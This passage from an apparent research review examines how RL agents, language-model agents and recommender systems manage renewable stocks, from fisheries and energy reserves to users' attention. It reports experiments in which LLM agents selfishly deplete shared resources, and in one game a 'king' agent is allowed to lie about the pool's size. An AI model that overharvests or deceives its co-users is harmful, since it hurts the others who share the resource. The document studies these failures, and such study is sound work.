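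Hamon and colleagues argue that ordinary training with resets would have prevented these cycles of growth and near-extinction. Their agents evolved rather than learning by Q-learning, so the collapse rate doesn't carry over directly to RL. Overharvesting was also easier to recover from than in the 2017 orchard, because a little food occasionally appeared on bare ground.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests RL on a logistic fishery with a single owner. Each method managed the fishery for one run of 500 steps, starting from a full stock with a growth rate of r = 0.4, and could catch at most 1.5 times the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) per step. The survey reports how much less profit each method earned than the best plan. Given its reported shortfall, the constant catch's profit of about 488 implies that the best plan earned about 935, which is the figure used to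 calculate the shares below.

| Method | Profit as a share of the best plan's |
|---|---|
| Estimate the growth curve, then plan ahead | 98% |
| Q-learning | 71% |
| Constant catch of half the MSY | 52% |
| Genetic algorithm that evolves constant catches | 24% |
| Take the largest profit at each step | 19% |

The owner that took the largest immediate profit emptied the fishery in about fifteen steps. Two methods that estimated the growth curve did almost as well as the best plan, but they were given its logistic form and only had to estimate the parameters. Q-learning was not given this form and lost over a quarter of the possible profit while learning, although it still did better than a cautious constant catch.

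Even in this simulation, an empty fishery could restock by chance, because the model added random growth with a standard deviation of 3% of carrying capacity. A Q-learner could therefore recover from mistakes that would have been permanent in a real stock.

### Learning to set quotas in simulation

Resets can also be useful because a manager with a good simulation can let an agent destroy the simulated stock as often as it needs to, and deploy the agent only after it has learned. Carl Boettiger, an ecologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have used this approach to train agents that set fishing quotas.

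*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that observed a simulated fish stock each year and chose the catch. Its reward was the discounted catch, with no bonus for conservation, and it was not given the stock's growth equation. Over 100 test runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the optimal policy. Like that policy, it stopped fishing when the stock was low, and on average it left slightly more fish in the water than the optimal policy did.

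The same study trained an agent to protect an ecosystem that was slowly approaching a tipping point. Protection was expensive, and at first the agent earned less than a simple fixed policy. It overtook the fixed policy after about 200 steps because it kept most of its ecosystems away from the tipping point, while random shocks pushed more and more of those under the fixed policy past it. In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the agent stopped protecting it, much like the owner who liquidates a stock that is too low to be worth rebuilding.

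*Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) tested RL on more complicated fisheries. With one species, RL rediscovered the sole owner's best rule, which is to leave a fixed target stock. With three interacting species, two of them fished, RL earned more than standard rules and caused fewer near-extinctions. The reward in these simulations included a penalty for letting a stock fall too low, so the agents had a reason to conserve besides protecting future catches.

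An agent can even learn to wait years for a harvest. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. Very large generations of young fish appeared at random, about once every forty years. The agents were scored on their total harvest over 1,000 years, without discounting, and saw only survey results with errors of about 10%.

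When every kilogram of fish counted equally, RL was no better than simpler rules. It scored 250 on average, compared with 253 for a simple rule with optimized settings and 237 for catching the best fixed share every year. These differences are small relative to the standard deviation between runs, which was about 25.

When only large, older fish counted toward the score, an agent that saw both the size of the stock and the average weight of the fish scored 127, while the best simple rule scored 96. After a large generation appeared, this agent held back, then fished heavily about 8 to 15 years later. It was trained with PPO, the same method whose agents never recovered in the shared orchard. PPO can therefore learn to delay harvesting when a single agent controls the stock and can later catch the fish it spares.

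The training took six million simulated years, which no real fishery could provide, so the simulation has to model the stock's growth accurately. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues applied their trained agent to the record of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply. In most years the agent would have set a much lower quota than the actual catch, and it would eventually have closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered, because the agent learned from a simulated stock and its quotas were never applied to the real one.

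## How language-model agents manage a shared stock

Unlike an RL agent trained in a simulated fishery, a language-model agent usually has to manage a stock without practice. It relies on what it learned from its training text, which probably includes a good deal about overfishing.

### Five fishers and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies copy or adapt. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, then learns what the others took and can discuss it with them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery closes permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners sharing a river.

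The maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. A sole owner would conserve this lake at any discount factor γ above 0.5, because each ton left in a half-empty lake becomes two. But if five agents split the regrowth equally, each gets back at most 0.4 tons for every ton it leaves, so restraint benefits an agent only if the others respond with restraint too. An agent that takes 60 tons while the other four take 10 each can do so only once, whereas each agent in a group that keeps to 10 tons apiece has caught 60 tons after six months and 120 after twelve.

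The table gives averages over 15 runs per model, five in each version of the game.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Months survived | Harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20–24 |

Four of the eight models in the last row exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. Their agents ended with an average of 20 tons each, a sixth of what they would have collected with steady restraint. The ranking at the top is less certain because a single run accounts for GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus.

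Discussion between harvests cut overuse by 21% among the four models that survived most often. Most of this discussion was negotiation, and in most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. On separate test questions, where models chose a harvest without discussion, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

Piatti and colleagues also tried a remedy from moral philosophy called universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent harvested 29 more units. But besides drawing attention to the combined effect of everyone's choices, the sentence gave the agents the sustainable limit, so they no longer had to calculate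 it.

Even successful groups were easy to disturb. When a newcomer with instructions to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the older agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Newer models, changed rules

van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and then tested models trained to reason step by step, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. This suggests part of the benefit Piatti and colleagues saw from universalization came from stating the limit explicitly.

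Scores from 2026 are hard to compare with the original ones because researchers have changed the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 among the strongest. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. Five agents need 35 units, while the lake can supply 50. When groups couldn't pass laws, the lake lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of 40 runs, but it lasted without any agent starving in only 52.5%.

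In a harsher version, the lake's capacity shrinks during the run from 100 units to 65. The total supply over twelve rounds just covers everyone's needs if the agents save in the early rounds. The lake lasted in only 20% of these runs.

Newer models also do worse without discussion. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model. With an ordinary prompt, the fishery lasted an average of 5.6 months out of twelve, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4. Two years earlier, the resource had lasted 9.3 months with GPT-4o, but those agents could talk to each other.

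### The shared energy reserve

The agents in the energy experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues couldn't talk to each other either. Their shared reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and refills by the logistic rule, so it refills fastest at 30 kWh, where every run starts. Each of the four agents needs 10 kWh a night and collects 7.25 kWh by day, so the group is 11 kWh short. An agent can store its surplus in a private battery, give some of it to the reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of demand, or draw on the reserve. Expensive grid power covers any remaining shortfall.

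The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of the same model in each run. Each model played ten runs in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in all. A run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents didn't know that.

In the four main conditions, demand stayed at 11 kWh and only the refill rate changed. All three models kept the reserve at or very near the MSY level, half its capacity, when the peak refill rate was 13.75 or 11 kWh a round, but not when the peak was below demand. The table shows the reserve's average shortfall from the MSY level over a run, as a percentage of that level. The last column shows when the reserve first ran empty with low reasoning effort and demand 20% above the peak refill rate.

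| Model | Demand 10% above peak | 20% above | 20% above, high reasoning effort | First empty (round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 39.4% | 46.3% | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 24.1% | 45.5% | 10.2% | 17.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.5% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 14.3 |

With demand 20% above the peak, 29 of the 30 low-effort runs emptied the reserve. More reasoning clearly helped Gemini, but the small changes for GPT and Grok could easily be due to chance.

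A small cut in use would have kept the reserve from running out. The reserve refilled by at most 9.17 kWh a night in this condition, so the group had to draw 1.83 kWh less each night, or about 0.46 kWh per user. That is less than 5% of a user's nightly demand, and each user could switch off 3 kWh. Over 24 nights the group would have given up about 44 kWh. Once the reserve is empty, it no longer refills by itself, and the group is short by 11 kWh every night. Grok's copies emptied the reserve around round 14, so they faced about ten such nights, a shortfall of about 110 kWh. GPT's copies emptied it so late that much of their loss would have come after the run ended.

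Grok's results resemble those of a rule with no planning, in which each user stores its whole surplus and then draws exactly what its battery doesn't cover. Under this rule, the group's requests in the first twelve rounds would be 1.11 times the peak refill per round, the same as those of Grok's copies, and the reserve would run out in about the fourteenth round. The rule also keeps the reserve at half capacity or more when demand doesn't exceed the peak, so the good results in the easier conditions are weak evidence that the models were limiting their use.

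The instructions may also have misled the agents. They described the daily refill as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full." This is correct above half capacity, but below that the refill shrinks as the reserve empties, and the reserve began at exactly half. The agents saw the refill expected for the current round but no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't see that it was falling. Although the instructions warned that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity, an agent that took the description literally might have expected an emptier reserve to recover faster. Such an agent may have overused the reserve because it misunderstood how the reserve refills, rather than because it was indifferent to the future.

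### Why this does not measure a discount factor

In the calculation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, users who maximize only their own service sustain the reserve at a discount factor of γ = 0.95. With demand 20% above the peak, they fall 58.2% short of the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) level on average at γ = 0.90. Grok's shortfall was 57.6%, and GPT's was between the calculated values for γ = 0.91 and 0.92. The researchers warn against concluding from this that Grok discounts at 0.90.

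Different causes can lead to the same decline. The rule of drawing whatever the battery doesn't cover has no discount factor, yet it produces almost the same shortfall as selfish users with a discount factor of γ = 0.90. Agents could have a similar effect if they don't understand how the reserve refills or if they expect the others to drain it.

The implied γ also changes with the situation. In a fifth condition, the reserve refilled quickly but demand was higher, again 20% above the peak. Selfish users at γ = 0.90 fell 19.3% short, while the three models fell 63% to 72% short. Matching the models' shortfalls would take a γ below 0.90 for every model, including GPT, whose implied γ had been higher before. A fixed discount factor inside the model would not change when the reserve refilled faster.

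The calculation is also approximate. It assumes an endless future and covers only users who contribute, switch off and draw constant fractions, whereas the agents could respond to the state of the reserve in every round.

### One agent with its own stock

Sharing complicates all of these results, so a useful check is whether a language model can manage a stock that nobody else touches. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, such a stock for ten runs of 100 steps each. The model saw the full record of its earlier harvests and their results. After each harvest, the next stock was

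(remaining stock + 1)¹·¹,

up to a maximum of 20 units. Even an empty stock regrew by one unit, so no mistake was final.

Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, which slowed the stock's regrowth. GPT-4o-mini let the stock fill up and then harvested too little, often in a repeating pattern. In one run, it was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units at step 100 with the stock at its maximum, though it could have taken 5 units at every step and kept the stock full.

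Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models were copying their own earlier actions instead of responding to the stock. This is plausible given a result from another task in the study, in which GPT-4o-mini had to keep a quantity near a target of 100. In one run it began increasing each addition by 5 units, and by the end it was adding 325 units in a single step and had overshot the target by almost 11,000. The researchers list other possible causes, such as a learned tendency to maximize, but did not test them against each other. They report no average scores, so the size of the overharvesting is unclear.

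### Groups of hundreds

Running hundreds of language models in every round of a game takes a lot of computation, so Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had each model write a strategy in words and translate it into a short program. The programs then played the game. The researchers asked for half of the strategies to be selfish and half to serve the group.

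In each of the 20 rounds of their shared-stock game, each program chooses between a light harvest and one twice as large. The stock stays full if all harvest lightly, but nothing is left to regrow if all harvest heavily in the same round. The researchers scored each group's total reward from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded strategies. In groups of 64, even its group-minded programs scored only about 50%. Group-minded programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well in groups of up to 256. Selfish majorities did worse as groups grew.

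Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. The population ended with a score of 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64. In the simulation with groups of 64, only 19% of users still asked for group-minded strategies at the end.

The difference arises partly because each program affects the stock less in a larger group. If one program in a group of four switches to heavy harvesting while the rest stay light, the next round's stock is about 16% smaller, which reduces that program's own later earnings. In a group of 64, the same switch shrinks the stock by only 0.8%, so heavy harvesters out-earn their neighbors for longer and more users copy them.

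Selfish instructions did not always lead to depletion. In groups of four, the stock did well even though users with selfish Gemini strategies made up 41% of the final population. Larger groups carried a greater risk of poor outcomes in every variation the researchers tried, although the exact results depend on how strongly users favor high earners when they copy. Real users might stay with a product out of habit, which would slow the decline.

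### One agent with more power

The agents in these games have equal rights. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave agents unequal rights in a game where four of them share a pool worth up to $120. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. An ordinary agent can take up to $30 a round. In one version, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In another, a "king" chooses last and may take everything that remains. A third version also lets the king lie to the others about the size of the pool.

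The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs per entry.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by about 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie.

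The high scores under equal power don't mean these models have solved GovSim. Borah's agents earn one point for each $3 they take, but they also earn points every round from whatever they leave in the pool. The group would earn the most by taking nothing. In GovSim, agents earn nothing from fish until they catch them, so restraint is harder.

A group can also count as surviving even if it empties the pool in the last round. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents earned exactly 920 points in every run with equal power, which is the total for taking the sustainable $60 in each of the first eleven rounds and the whole pool in the twelfth. They probably did this, since they knew how many rounds remained and a well-informed planner with a fixed ending would do the same.

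The kings' behavior is harder to explain as good planning. Suppose the other three take their sustainable share of $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all earns 25 points and ends the game. If he takes only $15, he earns 20 points and can do the same in the next round, so he is ahead after two rounds. Yet kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the others had left, and every pool collapsed almost at once. The four agents together earned about 42 points, compared with 1,032 under equal power.

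A king's power gives him less reason to conserve than the orchard agent had, because he can't stop the others from taking what he spares, whereas that agent could drive its rivals away.

### Which explanation fits

Copying past actions may account for GPT-4o-mini's cycles in *BioBlue*, but it can't explain the worst collapses. Many GovSim groups exhausted their resource in the first month, before they had any past actions to copy, and the energy agents saw no record of their earlier choices.

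Self-interest is a more plausible explanation, particularly in large groups, where each user bears little of the damage. But many of the agents did badly even by selfish standards. A GovSim agent that ends with 20 tons when 120 were available hasn't served itself well, and neither has a king who ends the game in the first round. Self-interest explains such results only if the agents were also very impatient or expected the others to take everything anyway.

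Yuan and colleagues argue that the resource in GovSim collapses because of a coordination failure in which agents expect the others to harvest heavily and so have a reason to harvest first. Their evidence is mixed. They tested three prompting methods that ask each agent to predict what the others will do. Compared with the ordinary prompt, two made the resource last longer and one made it collapse sooner.

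The researchers' own method worked better. It asks each agent to consider whether the group is competing for the same resource and how to divide it, and then to take the share its role suggests. With this method, the resource lasted an average of 85% of the twelve months, compared with 27% under the ordinary prompt. Removing the question about competition lowered the average from 85% to 58%, which the researchers attribute to agents dividing up the whole pool instead of only the part that would regrow. Such agents coordinate by taking equal shares but fail to plan for regrowth.

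Poor planning therefore seems to be part of the problem, and it is the only one of the four explanations that accounts for a lone agent overharvesting from the start. In GovSim, the models that more often chose a sustainable harvest on test questions also survived much longer. But GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount on all 50 of Borah's test questions and still emptied the pool when it played the king. It could work out the right harvest when asked but didn't use that ability when choosing its own, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the overharvesting.

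Extra reasoning should help if agents can plan but don't, but the results vary by model. It saved most of the reserve for Gemini and had no measurable effect for GPT or Grok. Among Borah's six models, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the weakest even with equal power. Rehm found that extended reasoning helped groups under severe scarcity, but tested this only where agents could also pass their own laws.

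The most likely explanation is that many of these models meet their immediate need or take what the rules allow without working out what happens if they continue, and that this habit is worse in a group because no agent can fix it alone. Conversation probably helps because it gives an agent the chance to propose a limit.

### Small models, few runs and suggestive prompts

Most of the 2026 experiments used small, cheap models, and none tested the strongest models available at the end of that year. Larger models did better in the original GovSim, so stronger ones might manage these stocks well. But newer models won't necessarily do better in every version. GPT-5 emptied the pool in every run with a king, while the older GPT-4o never did.

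Five runs per condition is also a small sample. A model with a true survival rate of 70% would survive all five runs about one time in six. Piatti and colleagues and Borah also set the models to choose their most likely output every time, which can make repeated runs resemble each other and shows little about how behavior varies in normal use. The energy experiment is stronger in this respect because it used ten runs per condition, and in each model, every run with demand above the peak had a larger shortfall than every run with demand equal to the peak.

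The models may also recognize the game. Fisheries and pastures are textbook examples of the tragedy of the commons, and newer models may have read about GovSim itself. Recognition could explain why the fishery was the easiest of the three versions for the original models and for Qwen3.5, although all three follow the same equations. Piatti and colleagues suggest another reason, that the fishery involves one quantity while the other versions involve two, such as sheep and grass. Either way, a good score in the fishery may not carry over to a stock that doesn't resemble it. The energy reserve is less familiar, which makes its results more relevant to real deployments, even though its refill rule is artificial.

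Agents' behavior also depends on their prompts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to protect its own electricity supply but didn't ask it to preserve the reserve. They left that instruction out to test whether an agent would conserve the reserve for its own later benefit, but a company could add it. When Willis and colleagues changed the requested attitude from selfish to group-minded, the average rate of light harvesting by GPT-5.4 Mini's programs rose from 15% to 67%. Rehm found an even larger effect in votes on whether to remove an agent from a fishery that couldn't feed everyone. Agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after reading one added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest.

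## When the stock is a user's attention

The agents in the last section drew down simulated stocks, but commercial software already harvests the interest of real people. A recommendation system chooses which video, song or post a user sees next, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. Someone who watches for three hours may be tired of the service by the end and eager to watch again two days later. The company earns more today by showing more items or ads, but earns less later if the user returns less often.

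### A model of breaks

Several large services train their recommendation systems to keep people watching, yet also suggest that users take breaks. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) asked when a break would benefit the service itself. They borrowed the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. Use of the service is the predator and the user's interest is the prey. Use grows when interest is high but also depletes it, and interest regrows when left alone.

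Let V be how often the user visits and S the user's interest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let f be the share of visits at which the service shows an item, so that it suggests a break at the remaining 1 − f. Then

growth of visits = βfSV − αV,

growth of interest = rS(1 − S) − δfSV.

In the first equation, β measures how effectively appealing items bring the user back, and α is the rate at which visits fall off without them. In the second, rS(1 − S) is logistic growth with a carrying capacity of 1, and δ measures how quickly each item uses up interest. Saig and Rosenfeld write γ for the growth rate r, but their γ is unrelated to discounting.

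Visits stay constant when βfS = α, so interest settles at

S = α/(βf).

If the service never suggests a break, f is 1 and interest settles at α/β, regardless of the growth rate r. Like boats in the open-access fishery, visits increase until interest falls to that level.

Interest stays constant when δfV = r(1 − S). Replacing f with α/(βS) gives the long-run number of visits:

V = β/(αδ) × rS(1 − S).

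The first factor is fixed, and the second is the logistic growth curve. Visits are therefore highest when interest is at half its maximum, the same point that gives a fishery its maximum sustainable yield (MSY). To hold interest at 1/2, the service must show an item at 2α/β of visits, so the best share of breaks is

1 − 2α/β.

This is positive only if α/β is below 1/2. If α/β is between 1/2 and 1, interest is already above half its maximum without any breaks, and adding breaks would only reduce visits. If α/β is 1 or more, the user eventually leaves whatever the service does.

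The table shows the long-run results when α/β = 0.25. Visits and items shown are relative to a service that never suggests a break.

| Share of breaks | Interest | Visits | Items shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 119 | 89 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 133 | 67 |
| 67% | 0.75 | 100 | 33 |
| 75% or more | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Suggesting a break at half of all visits doubles the user's interest and raises visits by a third. But the number of items shown falls by a third, because the model counts a visit as use even when it ends in a suggested break. A company that sells one ad with each item would earn most by never suggesting a break, even in the long run. A company that earns more from interested users might do better with breaks, since users are twice as interested when they see each item.

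More appealing recommendations make depletion worse. In a service without breaks, doubling β lowers α/β from 0.5 to 0.25 and halves interest. Visits still rise by 50%, so a company that tracked only visits would see an improvement. Visit counts can also be misleading in the short run, because in the model they start to drop only some time after interest has run low.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested a method that estimates α/β for each user and sets that user's breaks accordingly. They used a million film ratings from the MovieLens website to simulate how often 1,000 users would return. The method raised use by 5.98% compared with never suggesting a break. A simpler rule, which suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed limit, did harm when the limit was slightly too low.

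All the users were simulated and followed a step-by-step version of the same equations, with some added variation, so the gain shows that the method works if people behave roughly as the model assumes. The model also assumes that interest regrows from any level above zero and that visits eventually follow, whereas a real user who deletes an app may never return.

### What happens when a service shows more ads

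The best field evidence concerns ads. An ad earns money when it appears or is clicked, but it may also lead users to ignore later ads or use the service less.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes research at Google on "ads blindness," in which users become less inclined to click on ads after seeing poor ones. Good ads make users more inclined to click. These changes are hard to detect in an ordinary experiment, because a group that sees different ads will click differently even if its attitude to ads hasn't changed.

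*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes a simple way to measure how ads change users' behavior. Two groups see different ads, usually for about three months, and then both see the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from a change in the users. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also compared users who had been seeing the new ads for a long time with a fresh sample who saw them for only one day.

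Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually moved to a new level and stayed there. The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, and call the idea that more ads mean more money "misguided when taking the long view."

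Willingness to click on ads resembles a renewable stock in that overuse lowers it and it can recover. But it also depends heavily on the quality of the ads, so showing fewer ads may not restore it if the remaining ads are bad. A company that halves its ads will probably drop the worst ones first, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from showing fewer ads rather than better ones.

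The music service Pandora tested the quantity of ads more directly. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to hear different numbers of ads and kept each person in the same group throughout. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed almost 35 million listeners, divided into nine test groups and a larger control group that heard the usual number of ads. The table compares the control group with the groups that heard the fewest and the most ads. The listening figures are for the final month, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

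| Group | Ads per hour | Hours listened (control = 100) | Total ads heard (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.08%. The loss grew for 12 to 15 months before leveling off at about three times what a one-month trial would have found. In a second Pandora trial, with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* also found that listening took more than a year to stabilize.

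The delay suggests that the ads were wearing down something that builds up over time, such as a habit of listening. If people had only disliked each ad as it played, listening would have dropped almost at once. Goli and colleagues mention habit as one possible reason for the delay, but also note that listeners may take a long time to notice a small increase in ads. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only 18% came from shorter listening on the days when people did use Pandora.

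Even so, the group with the most ads heard about 75% more ads in total than the group with the fewest, because it listened only 4.5% less. Listening fell almost linearly as the number of ads per hour rose. If that trend continued far beyond the range tested, the total number of ads heard would peak at about 26 per hour, when listening would be half of what it would be without ads. This extrapolation is too long to give a reliable figure, and revenue would probably peak much sooner, since advertisers might pay little for the twenty-sixth ad in an hour. But it suggests that Pandora was far from depleting its listeners in the sense used here.

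A manager at Pandora who relied on a one-month trial would have underestimated the loss by two-thirds, but that mistake would not have changed which group heard the most ads. Google users who have learned to ignore ads click less on all of them, so each bad ad also reduces what the good ones earn.

### Trials in which ads did little harm

Two large trials gave less reason to worry. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld almost all ads from a random 0.5% of its users, starting when they open an account. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads in 13 countries (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices to give people a reason to answer honestly.

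The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. This gap was not statistically significant, and the survey would probably have detected a difference larger than $3.18. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Removing the ads would therefore increase the time users spend on Facebook by about 10%, but the company would earn very little revenue from that time.

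The survey reached only people who had used Facebook within the past month, so it left out anyone ads had driven away. This is a serious gap, because at Pandora about 40% of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using the service. Four of the seven researchers also worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

In the other trial, more prominent ads increased use. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) analyzes an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a search engine. For two months, one group saw the usual ads, while the other saw some of them at the side of the page instead of the center. The change affected 17% of the ads that would have appeared in the center, according to *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024).

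The group with more prominent ads made 2.47% more searches, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended. The difference was larger among people who had earlier searched for a rival engine, who presumably found it easier to switch. Sahni and Zhang concluded from how much people used the search engine that they preferred the version with more prominent ads. They did not ask users whether they were satisfied.

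Their explanation is that the ads supplied information that the ordinary results lacked. A new website takes time to rise in the rankings, but it can buy an ad immediately. The newest tenth of websites received 10% more visits when ads were more prominent. An ad that helps someone find what they want may make them more interested in returning, so not every ad depletes the user's attention.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) found limits to this benefit on another search service, where use was lower at each higher level of advertising. At the heaviest levels, use kept falling during the experiment, and the trend suggested it would have fallen further if the trial had continued. Both results could hold if a few relevant ads help users and many ads get in their way, though differences between the services could also explain why the results differ.

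### Adjusting the harvest to each user

The same number of ads may be too many for some users and fewer than necessary for others. The messaging company Snap withholds certain ads from random groups of users to learn how much those ads reduce use. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap uses the results to estimate each user's sensitivity to ads every week, for hundreds of millions of people. When Snap chooses an ad for someone, it can then weigh the immediate revenue against the expected loss of later use, much as the sole owner of a fishery weighs today's catch against future catches.

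A cruder approach is to show more ads to people who watch more. In *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, the share of ads rose over each account's first 1,000 videos, regardless of how the account engaged with them. One suggested explanation is that the system treats continued scrolling as a sign of engagement.

Showing more ads to people who scroll more is sensible for a service if scrolling is a good measure of interest. But people may keep scrolling out of boredom or habit after their interest has faded, much as a fishing fleet's catch rate can stay high while the stock of fish shrinks. The service would then increase its ads when it should reduce them.

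### Recommending for return visits

Companies can also train recommendation systems to bring users back, instead of only maximizing engagement in the current session. This is hard because return visits are rare compared with clicks, and it's often unclear which recommendation caused a return. Most recent systems therefore use an early behavior that predicts a later return as the reward.

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has tried several versions of this. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking model trained to predict whether someone would save an image and then return to it, usually within a week. In a two-month trial with about 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by 0.10% and total time spent rose by 0.39%.

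Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched more widely for behavior that came before a lasting increase in use among people who had rarely used Pinterest for two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Light browsing across many topics was a bad sign once they controlled for how many images each person had seen, though it had looked promising before that adjustment.

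Pinterest raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, and weekly users by 0.1%, by rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions. It also tried penalizing images that people opened and abandoned within a second. This improved results on the home page, but a longer test showed that less active users were returning less often. Shortening the limit to half a second for those users fixed the problem.

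On the Japanese job site Wantedly Visit, the stock is the pool of job seekers. The site had recommended the candidates most likely to match with a company, so people who already had many matches received even more attention, while those with few tended to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes a new ranking that moved candidates up the list if recruiters had rarely contacted them but they had a reasonable chance of a match. In a four-week trial with roughly 20,000 job seekers in each group, the odds of leaving were about 4% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128).

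The effects at Pinterest are small but statistically significant, and 0.1% of its more than 500 million users is over 500,000 people. But they are weak evidence that these systems take less of users' attention. Time spent rose along with return visits in both Pinterest studies, so the systems seem to have found content that brings people back without taking up less of their time. The trials also lasted two months at most, while the effect of ads at Pandora took more than a year to develop.

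### Changing what users want

Unlike a fishing fleet, a recommendation system can make its stock come back to it, by changing users' tastes and habits. A user may return often because of a habit they would rather not have. High retention is therefore weaker evidence of a healthy stock than a large fish population is.

The breaks model shows how this could happen. Suppose the service never suggests a break, and it strengthens the user's habit so that visits fall off half as fast when there are no appealing items. This halves α, so α/β drops from 0.25 to 0.125. The user's interest also halves, yet visits rise by 17%.

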